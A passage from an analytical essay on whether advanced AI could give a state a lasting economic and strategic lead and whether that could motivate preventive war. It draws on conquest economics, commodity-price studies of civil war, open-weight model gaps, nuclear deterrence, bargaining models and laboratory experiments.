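Brooks argues that conquering an advanced economy would bring less than it once did, even if nobody resisted. A country that used to make whole cars might now make only the transmissions, while factories in other countries make the engines and body panels. A conqueror would have to buy the missing parts, build new plants or conquer more countries. It could try to sell the transmissions, but carmakers would look for other suppliers because they would expect sanctions, damaged transport links or another war. Brooks notes that production is most dispersed in research-intensive industries, which are also the most useful for military power.

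Skilled work is also hard for a conqueror to exploit. Machines shipped home may be of little use without workers who can run them. Investors will hesitate to fund risky new products under a ruler who might confiscate the profits. An occupier can see whether a labourer is digging, but it can't easily tell whether an engineer is stuck on a hard problem or pretending to be. Closer supervision would probably reduce innovation.

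Liberman anticipated part of this argument. He thought computers and cameras would help an occupier monitor people more than they would help those people resist. Brooks largely accepts his point about resistance and bases his case on lost investment and innovation instead. AI that could assess an engineer's work might weaken that case too.

Companies can also get through investment much of what governments once sought through conquest. In 1989 American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and Brooks thinks this helps explain why the United States has no wish to conquer Canada. A government would have less reason to rely on investment if it expected a rival to shut out its companies.

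Brooks concedes that none of these arguments is decisive alone, and that there have been too few recent conquests of advanced countries to test them properly. The absence of such conquests is weak evidence for a low s, because nuclear weapons, the destructiveness of modern war and norms against aggression could each explain it.

His argument also doesn't explain why powerful states no longer conquer even countries whose wealth is easy to extract. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz address this question in *Crude Calculations* (2021). Their explanation starts with the conqueror's own productivity, which affects the profits of conquest in opposite directions. Conquest has a higher opportunity cost for a productive country, which gives up more when it diverts people and money from its own economy. But a productive country can also afford better-equipped forces, which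 might make conquest easier.

In *Productive Pacifists*, Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020) link the decline of conquest for profit to the rise of states that live mainly from production. They argue that states dependent on income from land keep a stronger economic motive to take territory. If they are right, growth from production at home makes a state less interested in conquest, but the same growth might have little effect on a government that lives off its control of natural resources.

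### Coffee, oil and civil war

There is more evidence from civil wars, and commodity prices provide something close to an experiment. A change in the world price of coffee or oil alters incomes in the places that produce it, and local fighting rarely causes the change.

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, describe two opposite ways higher incomes can affect violence. Higher wages can reduce it, because people give up more by joining an armed group (the opportunity cost effect). More money within an armed group's reach can increase it, because there is more to gain by fighting (the rapacity effect).

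Dube and Vargas compared changes in violence during Colombia's civil war across municipalities that depended to different degrees on coffee and oil. When coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, violence rose more in the areas that grew more coffee. Wages there had fallen, so recruits had less to lose by joining armed groups. When oil prices rose, violence increased more in the oil region. Oil production employs few people but brings in a lot of public revenue, and armed groups took some of what local governments received.

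Research across many countries was less clear at first. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman used data on 65 commodities and 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and found little evidence that higher agricultural prices made civil war less likely to break out.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin combined results from many such natural experiments. According to Ciccone's *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (2025), it found that higher agricultural prices reduced armed conflict in producing regions, while higher prices for oil, gas and artisanal minerals (those mined by hand or with simple tools) increased it. Prices of commercially mined minerals had no effect. The main exception to the agricultural finding was the outbreak of full civil wars, for which the meta-analysis relied on Bazzi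 and Blattman.

Ciccone re-examined that exception using Bazzi and Blattman's own data. Studies of this kind usually combine a country's export prices into one index, weighting each commodity by its share of exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated these shares over time, using averages from two to four years earlier. This can be misleading. If farmers abandon coffee because of growing unrest, for example, the index will change even if every price stays the same. Ciccone therefore kept each country's shares fixed, so that only prices could move the index.

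With fixed shares, a rise of one standard deviation (roughly 20%) in agricultural prices over three years reduced the yearly risk of a new civil war by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about 30% of the usual risk. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, a similar rise reduced it by about 1.6 points, from a usual level of 2.6%. A conflict counted as a civil war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year.

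This strengthens the case for an opportunity cost effect but doesn't settle it. In the African data, the combined effect of three years of price changes was −0.253 with fixed export shares and −0.127 with changing ones. The standard errors were 0.125 and 0.092, so the two methods could be measuring the same effect, even though only the first estimate is statistically significant. When Ciccone used only each country's main agricultural export, the effect for all countries over the full period was not significant either.

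### Wealth that people can seize without destroying it

Higher commodity prices seem to reduce fighting when the income depends on people working in peace, and to increase it when armed groups can seize the income intact. Coffee takes many people to grow and pick, and much of its value reaches them as wages. Oil takes far fewer workers to produce, and the revenue collects in places that an armed group can take over or threaten.

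Offshore oil helps to separate the value of a resource from the ease of seizing it. Ciccone cites a study by Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei of 132 countries from 1962 to 2009, which found that when oil prices rose, conflict escalated in countries rich in onshore oil but eased in those with offshore oil. Offshore platforms bring in revenue for the government but are hard for rebels on land to capture. The government may also spend some of the extra money on defending itself or buying support.

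Artisanal mining employs many people, yet higher prices bring more conflict, probably because armed groups can tax the miners or steal gold and diamonds at the pit while the digging continues. Dependence on labour therefore protects wealth only if coercion ruins the work. French factories kept producing under German occupation, so their dependence on workers did not protect them. Brooks argues that coercion would harm research and design much more.

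When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it could seize the oil in the ground but not the money in the banks. According to Brooks, Iraqi forces searched the banks' computers in Kuwait City and found that someone had already transferred the money abroad electronically.

### From civil wars to great powers

Most of this evidence concerns rebels and governments in poorer countries. Coffee prices affect violence partly because they change what a potential recruit can earn elsewhere. But the United States and China have standing armies, and a preventive strike would need few new recruits. Automated forces would further weaken the link between wages and fighting. The opportunity cost effect might then depend on whether leaders were reluctant to spend money and computing power on a war.

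The rapacity effect may carry over better, since it depends on what the winner can obtain, not on who fights. But rebels can profit from a single oil town, whereas a state that wanted to exploit a nuclear-armed rival would first have to survive the war. A dominant state might also use threats to extract wealth without occupying territory. In that case, s could be high even if conquest was unprofitable, and a declining state would still have reason to fear the future.

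The price changes in these studies are also mostly temporary, while AI forecasts concern a lasting rise in wealth. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a lasting rise would not by itself change the incentive to fight. A high coffee price also lowers V, whereas an expected AI boom raises it, so an approaching boom is more like a fall in coffee prices than a rise.

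## Whether a leading state could capture and hold the value of advanced AI

A conqueror may struggle to profit from an occupied country, but a state that led the world in AI might not need to occupy one. It could grow so fast that other economies became insignificant beside its own, or it could refuse to share the technology that made it rich. A rival's motive for preventive war depends on how likely this advantage is and how long it would last, since few leaders would fight over one that they expected to disappear within months.

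### Leading, profiting and dominating

Having the best AI, taking most of the new wealth and controlling other states each have their own requirements. People who expect the AI race to have a winner often assume that the country with the best AI will also achieve the other two.

A country leads in AI if it has better models than anyone else or more computing power to run them. To take most of the wealth AI creates, it also has to stop others from getting similar models elsewhere and own, or charge for, much of what AI makes more productive, such as factories and mines. To control other states, it must be able to force them to accept outcomes they would otherwise resist. Against a nuclear-armed state, it must be able to prevent or survive retaliation.

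A decisive strategic advantage is the strongest kind of lead. Bostrom's original definition, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, requires advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* requires that a state be able to keep its position indefinitely, so a state could meet Bostrom's definition for a year or two without meeting this one.

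Being slightly ahead would probably not be enough for a state to capture or hold the value of advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state with AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, but not rivals at level 29. The leading state would also have to turn its models into large numbers of working weapons and stay in control of its own AI. A very rapid improvement in AI could create the necessary lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely. If control were lost, no state would have the advantage.

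### How far behind the followers are

The best current evidence on the size of the lead comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

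The gap has not followed a clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November 2026.

Other measurements give longer gaps. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January on its own index. The gap also varies by skill. Cybersecurity matters more for military power than most benchmarks do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a gap of four to seven months in that field, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*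 (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest leading models.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 suggested the American lead was much shorter than the estimates of six to twelve months that had reassured American policymakers. All these figures compare published models, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so the true lead could be longer.

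A lead of a few months in AI could also mean a small or a large lead in wealth or power, depending on how fast economies grow. Suppose two economies follow the same path, one of them three months behind. If output doubles every 30 years, the leader's economy is less than 1% larger. If output doubles every year, it is 19% larger, and if output doubles every month, it is eight times as large. But economies also need chips, factories and electricity, so getting an AI model three months late does not put a whole economy exactly three months behind.

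### What a state can seize, withhold or copy

Different parts of AI wealth are exposed to rivals in different ways.

| Part of AI wealth | Can a rival take it? | Can the owner withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, by copying, but the owner keeps the original | Only with better security than companies have now |
| Training methods | Yes, by imitation, hiring or spying | Not for long |
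| Advanced chips | Existing stocks, but not the ability to make more | Yes, while few firms can make them |
| Data centres and power stations | Only by occupying the territory | Yes |
| Access to AI services | No | Yes, by closing accounts |

Model weights are the numbers a system learns in training. A thief who copies them catches up with the owner, but the owner still has them, so theft narrows a lead without transferring it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. Only level 5 would protect companies against a determined effort by a powerful state, and they could not reach it in a few months. A competitor can also train its own model on a better model's answers to paying customers, a practice called distillation.

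Some methods spread even without theft. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. Davidson thinks the graph alone made it much easier for others to build similar models.

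Chips are easier to withhold because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. Yet DW reports that China has cut the United States' lead in AI from as much as five years to a few months, despite American restrictions on chip exports. The restrictions may still matter more for running AI than for building it. A country with a stolen or imitated model but few chips could run only a small number of copies, while the leader might have millions doing research and designing factories.

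An attacker would find data centres and power stations much easier to destroy than to use. The owner could delete the weights before losing the site, and the attacker would still need replacement chips. A state that launches a preventive war is therefore more likely to try to deny a rival its AI than to take it.

### Who would collect the gains

Even if the United States kept its lead, the American government might not collect most of the benefits. Davidson imagines American AI systems showing German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. A single American AI company could charge a monopoly price for this service. If several companies competed, they would undercut one another, and the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots.

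Cheap models from other countries make it harder to charge high prices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, and that the two models perform about equally on Moonshot's own benchmarks. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, but that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If this pattern holds, the leader would earn large profits from the newest uses of AI, while older uses would become cheap everywhere.

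Cheap technology doesn't guarantee that wealth will spread evenly. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A large industrial economy such as China's is much better placed than Mali's to use AI that others have developed.

To keep the gains from advanced AI at home, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. This would reduce the country's output in the short run, and Chinese AI companies might take the customers. The government would also have to share the gains with any allies whose markets and suppliers it needed.

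A company might also outgrow its own government. In Davidson's example, an AI company with a temporary monopoly starts with $1 trillion of factories and equipment and doubles them every month. After nine months it would own $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, because physical capital would probably double only about once a year just after AGI arrives and the government would have strong reasons to intervene. He considers it more plausible if AI first improves very rapidly through better software.

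Foreign leaders may not find the division between companies and government reassuring. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a study of Chinese military researchers who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival might expect the US government to take over or buy whatever American companies built, even if officials had no such plan.

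### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's main argument is that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, a country could invest its output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output to invest. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. Davidson represents this with

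Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that determines how strongly size speeds up growth.

Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%. The formula would make the larger economy infinite at some date, though real limits would stop growth well before then. When 90% of the time to that date has passed, the leader has 86% of world output. When 99% has passed, it has 98%. Both sides follow the same formula, and the leader pulls ahead only because it started larger.

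The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks AI could give the United States that much, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of a quarter cannot grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, the American share would reach about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

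No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to reproduce ASML's chipmaking machines if it stopped trading. But the rest of the world would suffer too. If a break in trade cut output everywhere to a third, a country with 60% of world output would keep that share. With economies doubling every year or faster, the leader might soon recover its lost output.

The spread of technology is a stronger objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc led by the United States is most likely to make that effort, by extending its current export controls on chips. A small group that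 had seized power might also do so.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become much harder once AI does the research, because no human would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. If rivals could no longer copy the leader, an attack would be one of the few ways left to stop it.

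A bloc could also break up. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could outgrow the other 25. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this risk would restrain a bloc with a common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a split.

### Making a lead permanent

Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and others could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could stay ahead by claiming resources in space while it still had the lead. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the remaining energy and keep that share after losing its technological lead. It is less clear whether it could take more than its share of output, because other countries would have strong reasons to object.

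A leader might want to preserve its goals as well as its wealth. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Institutions have changed in the past because leaders died, their successors wanted different things, written rules proved ambiguous and subjects rebelled. Computers can store a detailed record of an institution's goals and correct any errors in it. AI systems could interpret the rules, and if the systems' aims began to drift, the institution could restore them from earlier copies. It could also replace soldiers and police with AI, so it would no longer depend on their loyalty.

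This argument assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and that no outside power is strong enough to overthrow the institution. Lock-in would therefore preserve existing dominance but not create it. If two nuclear-armed states each locked in their own institutions, the result could be a very long standoff.

### Fearon's case that nuclear weapons still decide

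In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a much richer state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. Before nuclear weapons, a state could destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its army. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities without winning on the battlefield, so a state with AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence to invade safely.

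A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent. Even if AGI predicted success, leaders would have no good way to check the prediction. The defender could also use decoys and choose some of its movements at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict without access to information about those choices. Fearon cites work by the researcher Edward Geist suggesting that combining the sensor data for such an attack may be beyond any computer. A cyberattack might disable nuclear forces, but probably only temporarily.

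Fearon thinks perfect defence is even less likely. An opponent could overwhelm a missile shield or find a way around it, and the defender could not test the complete system either. He makes an exception for AGI that could control people's minds, but notes that this ability would cause problems far beyond nuclear strategy.

North Korea is his main example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. It would be almost helpless against a determined great power without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, but with them it is quite secure against invasion. Despite its huge advantage in wealth and warheads, the United States has not even forced North Korea to stop developing weapons.

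Fearon expects AGI to affect lesser military contests. It could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent did not consider vital, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that AGI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed. The other side would then take countermeasures, which could themselves be dangerous. But he doubts that many leaders would see enough advantage in a first strike to risk it.

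### Losing wealth without losing a war

Nuclear weapons protect North Korea's government from invasion, but they have not made the country rich. A state that fell behind in AI could likewise keep its territory while missing most of the new wealth.

If a state with half of today's wealth were shut out of thousandfold growth, its share of the total would fall from 50% to 0.05%, even if nobody invaded or took anything from it. Fearon's argument rules this out only if the excluded state can use nuclear threats to demand a better outcome.

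Fearon says that a state can respond to coercion by risking nuclear war when the issue is important enough. Few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over an export licence or a cancelled AI service, but they might believe one over permanent economic irrelevance. Even then, the excluded state would struggle to choose when to make the threat, because the leader could bring about that irrelevance in many small steps, none worth a nuclear crisis.

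Nuclear weapons protect the leader as well, so a preventive attack could at best delay the leader's growth and might bring nuclear retaliation. Even where a state would lose a great deal by falling behind, fighting may not recover much of it.

### Whether deterrence could wear away

A very large economic lead might eventually weaken nuclear deterrence. In an interview with Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that if AI did undermine deterrence, a state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has survived mainly because defeating it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always afford to add more. Pimpale expects AI to cut the leader's costs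 of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, while its rival's costs stay the same.

A tenfold fall would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. In Pimpale's example of a reversal, the interceptor costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold fall. Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by at least two-thirds. Pimpale thinks this is possible because much of the price of components also reflects research, testing and paperwork.

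Cheaper hardware would not solve the testing problem Fearon raises. A state could buy far more sensors and interceptors and still not know whether they would all work together when needed. But it might gain influence without that certainty, because a rival that was no longer confident in its deterrent could give way in a crisis, even if the leading state would never have dared to attack.

Pimpale describes three choices for a rival of the leading state. It can build more weapons, but a richer opponent can outspend it. It can seek a treaty, but the leader has little reason to sign one that limits only its own advantage. Or it can try to close the gap by interfering with the leader's AI, which Pimpale notes works only if the rival acts early.

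### The size and duration of the power shift

These arguments imply very different values for the power shift (Δ). If Fearon is right, Δ is close to zero for anything a nuclear power regards as vital. If models and methods keep spreading within months, Δ could be larger but would soon disappear. If one country can outgrow the rest and lock in its position, a state that starts at parity could permanently lose almost everything, so Δ would be about 0.5. Pimpale's forecast implies a small Δ now and a large one in the 2030s.

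Duration can enter the calculation through w, the share of all future value, after discounting, that falls within the period of dominance. Suppose the two sides return to their earlier positions when that period ends. A state then gains from fighting only if

w × Δ(1−d) > d.

The table shows the largest share (d) that a war could destroy and still be worthwhile. It assumes that the benefits come in a steady flow, that leaders discount them at 3% a year, and that what the rival can pay today is trivial by comparison.

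| Dominance lasts | Limit on d if Δ = 0.3 | Limit on d if Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 5 years | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 10 years | 7.1% | 11.3% |
| 20 years | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Forever | 23.1% | 33.3% |

A lead as short as the one Raschka measures would almost never justify a war, even if it brought complete domination while it lasted. The danger comes from a short lead that lets a state gain something lasting, such as the resources of space or a rival's disarmament. A state that expected to lose its lead might also be tempted to use it while it could.

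Leaders would have to judge this without knowing which forecast was right. Suppose they saw a 90% chance that nothing important would change and a 10% chance that a rival would dominate them permanently. The expected Δ would be 0.05, and a war that destroyed less than about 4.8% of everything would seem worthwhile. A short conventional war might stay below that limit. But nuclear weapons, which make domination unlikely, also make it possible for such a war to escalate. If nuclear war would destroy 60% of everything, an 8% chance of escalation would be enough to remove the gain.

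## Why permanent stakes can make fighting now look better

In Powell's model, a state fights because its rival is about to grow stronger. Two states that expect to stay equally strong can also have a reason to fight, because eliminating the rival would end the yearly cost of deterring it. The longer and richer the future, the more a state could save by fighting a single war.

### Guns, butter and a war that ends the contest

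The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas modelled this in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000). In each of two successive periods, two sides divide their resources between guns, which produce nothing, and butter, which stands for everything useful. They then either agree on how to split all the butter or fight over it. Having more guns improves a side's chance of winning and so gets it a better settlement. War leaves only a share φ of the butter, so the share destroyed (d) is 1−φ. The winner takes what is left, and the loser drops out. A side's resources in the second period are γ times what it got in the first, so γ plays much the same part as the growth multiple V.

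If both sides survive to the last period, they settle, because victory would bring no later benefits. But they still buy guns to improve their bargaining position. Evenly matched sides each spend φ/(1+φ) of their resources on guns and keep 1/(1+φ) as butter. A side that has eliminated its opponent needs no guns and keeps everything.

Now suppose the two sides have 100 units of butter between them in the first period. With peace, each gets 50 now and 50γ/(1+φ) later, after paying for guns. With war, each has an even chance of getting 100φ now and 100φγ later, which is worth 50φ(1+γ) on average. Dividing both amounts by 50 gives the condition for war:

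φ(1+γ) > 1 + γ/(1+φ).

If war destroys 30% of everything and γ is 1, peace is worth about 79 units to each side and war is worth 70, so they settle. If γ is 10, peace is worth about 344 and war is worth 385, so they fight.

The most destruction the two sides would tolerate is about 22% at γ = 1, 28% at γ = 2 and 36% at γ = 10. It never exceeds about 38%, because when γ is very large, the first period hardly matters and the condition reduces to φ > 1/(1+φ), which holds only if more than 61.8% of everything survives.

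The limit exists because the gain from war comes entirely from saving on weapons. For a risk-neutral side, an even chance of getting everything is worth no more than getting half for certain, so dominance adds nothing by itself. A war between equals is therefore worth fighting only if it destroys a smaller share of the future than the two sides would spend on weapons in an armed peace.

Real states spend far less on arms than the model implies. At the 38% limit, each side also puts 38% of its resources into guns. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) cites average world military spending of about 2.5% of output in 2007. At that rate, war between equals would be worthwhile only if it destroyed less than 2.5% of everything, regardless of growth. Even that threshold assumes the winner could disarm completely, but if the United States defeated China,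 it would still want forces to deter Russia.

An AI arms race could make peace more expensive. If rivals expected to spend a fifth of their output on weapons and military AI indefinitely, the limit would rise to about a fifth. But *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on McBride and Skaperdas's work, argues that cooperation is more likely when war's destructiveness depends on how heavily the two sides are armed. In that case, heavy spending would raise both the cost of peace and the damage from war.

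McBride and Skaperdas stress that this motive for war doesn't require either side to be in decline. A side also can't remove the motive by borrowing to compensate its rival, as a rising state might in Powell's model, because both sides would still have to arm after the payment. Only an enforceable agreement to disarm would end the need to arm.

### Why Axelrod reached the opposite conclusion

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that a long future makes cooperation easier. He studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. In a typical version, each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 5.

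If a player who has been cheated never cooperates again, cheating gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round. A player therefore benefits from cheating only if the players expect, on average, less than one more round. The longer they expect to keep playing, the more they stand to lose by cheating.

Now suppose that an attack loses the attacker 10 points but puts the victim out of the game for good, after which the attacker earns 5 points a round instead of 3. The attacker comes out ahead only if it expects more than five further rounds, so a longer future makes attacking more attractive. This game differs from Axelrod's because the outcome of one round changes the players' strength in later rounds. A cheated player in Axelrod's game returns as strong as before and can retaliate, but a player eliminated in this game cannot.

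Both patterns appeared in the First World War. Axelrod found that units facing each other across the trenches for long periods often avoided killing one another. A raid could not remove the enemy from the opposite trench, and the survivors would take revenge. Their governments kept fighting long after a quick victory was clearly impossible. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that each side still hoped for dominance far into the future. Other possible explanations include leaders' fear of admitting that so many men had died for nothing.

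A war between nuclear powers could resemble either game. If the loser kept even a few missile submarines, it could still punish the winner, and a long future would then give both sides more reason for restraint.

### Laboratory tests

Researchers cannot easily measure how much weight leaders give to the future, and they cannot rerun a real crisis with a longer future at stake. But in a laboratory, they can change the length of a game and keep everything else the same.

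In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 students play Fearon's model for money. One player proposed how to split a prize, and the other accepted or fought. Fighting cost each of them a fifth of one round's prize, and the winner collected the whole prize in all later rounds. The proposer's chance of winning a fight was 30% in the first round and 70% from then on. After each round, the game had a 30% chance of continuing for half of the students and a 70% chance for the rest. Fearon's condition predicts peace in the shorter game and war in the longer one.

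Students played the series of games twice. The first time, they rejected about 55% of opening offers in both versions. The second time, they rejected 51% in the shorter game and 63% in the longer one, a difference that might be due to chance (p = 0.08). The result was clearer for offers of at least 70% of the prize, where the model predicts the sharpest contrast. Students rejected 35% of these generous offers in the shorter game and 61% in the longer one.

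The growing difference suggests that students learned how the game worked. Tingley also ran the longer version with a game theory class. After a lecture on repeated games, the students were about 9 percentage points more likely to reject offers, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The lecture had used the prisoner's dilemma, so the students had not simply learned to cooperate more.

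McBride and Skaperdas tested the motive to fight that comes from the cost of arms in an experiment with 72 UCLA students. Two equally strong players could split a prize of 100 points or fight, in which case a computer picked the winner at random. Each paid 30 points for arms in the first round either way, and a fight destroyed another 30. Players who split the prize kept splitting it and paying for arms in any later rounds. After a fight, the winner got 100 points in each later round without paying for arms, and the loser got nothing.

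Players who care only about average winnings do better by fighting if the chance of another round is above one in three. Students chose to fight 27% of the time when the game was certain to end after one round, 63% when the chance of continuing was 50%, and 66% when it was 75%. Either player could start a fight, so about half of the pairs fought in the one-round game and around nine in ten fought in the games that could continue.

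The increase from 50% to 75% made little difference, even though the average gain from fighting rose from 15 to 75 points. Players seem to have focused more on whether fighting would gain them points than on how many. Their arms also used up 60% of the prize, which made peace far more wasteful than it usually is for real states.

In *Preventive Wars*, a 2022 University of Nottingham discussion paper, Abbink, Dong and Huang instead varied the power shift and the cost of war. They recruited 470 students in Nanjing to play a two-stage game, with 10 tokens to divide in each stage. The rising player made the offers, and only the declining player could start a fight. A fight at either stage decided who got all 20 tokens. In the basic version, fighting cost each player 5 tokens, and the declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second.

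A fight in the first stage was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in that stage and had no reason to offer anything in the next, so the model predicts war. In another version, the declining player's chance of winning started at 70%. This reduced the value of fighting to 9 tokens, which the rising player could match.

| Version of the game | Prediction | Fights in the first stage | Fights after an offer of all 10 tokens |
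|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller power shift | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Players can exchange messages | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same opponent for all 20 games | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |

The smaller shift and the higher cost reduced fighting, as the model predicts, but neither eliminated it. At the higher cost, fighting nearly disappeared in later games, after rising players learned to offer everything they had in the first stage. In another version, rising players could make binding promises about the second stage, which should have prevented war. Declining players still fought in 44.3% of games, partly because many rising players promised too little.

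Repeated play made fighting less common in Nanjing, which can be reconciled with Tingley's result because fights had different consequences in the two games. Players in Nanjing started a new game with equal standing after every fight, so a loser could retaliate, as in Axelrod's game. In Tingley's experiment, a fight settled who would get the prize for the rest of the game.

### What students playing for small sums can show

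These experiments show that people respond to the incentives in the theory even when nobody mentions war, rivals or national honour. Students in two countries fought more when the future was longer, the power shift was larger or fighting cost less. Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders would instead fight less when the future is longer, and thinks experienced decision-makers might follow the model more closely, as the students did with practice.

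The experiments are much less useful for estimating how often real leaders would fight. Students rejected about half of the opening offers in Tingley's shorter game, where the model predicts no rejections. Some probably wanted to punish an unfair offer, which is easy to do when it costs only a few dollars. The participants in Nanjing earned about $10 on average. Leaders who start a war risk their own lives and those of millions of others, and they usually have advisers, generals and legislators who can object.

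The students also knew exactly how the odds would change and that, under the rules, a fight would end the contest. Leaders considering an attack on a rival's AI programme would know neither.

### Now-or-never reasoning about AI

The argument for attacking a rival before it develops advanced AI holds only if the chance to stop it will soon pass, its dominance would be nearly permanent, and an attack would remove the threat rather than delay it. Under those conditions, leaders would be comparing one war with indefinite subordination, and the great wealth they expect from AI would make subordination look worse. If the rival's dominance would fade within a few years, as it might if AI keeps spreading quickly, the state would have much less to gain from fighting.

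Leaders can also be wrong about whether the danger is real, and may learn more by waiting. Consider again the state that sees a 10% chance of permanent domination and a 90% chance that nothing will change, and suppose a war would destroy 4% of everything. Attacking gains the state 44 percentage points of everything if the danger is real and loses it 4 points if not, an average gain of 0.8 points.

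But if the state could wait and attack only once it knew the danger was real, it would gain up to 4.4 points on average. Waiting would therefore be better unless the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime was more than 82%. If the leaders already thought the danger was 50% likely, a 9% chance of losing the opportunity would be enough to favour attacking at once. Waiting is thus much more valuable to leaders who have serious doubts than to those who are nearly certain.

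Waiting is riskier if no obvious threshold of progress shows when to attack, because a government might recognise the danger only after the chance to attack had passed. Leaders who trusted neither their own intelligence services nor their rival's assurances might attack early because they would not expect a clear warning.

The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck once thought it foolish to let an enemy choose the moment for an inevitable war. He later grew more cautious and, according to Levy, as quoted by Tingley, compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

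### Attacks that only delay the rival

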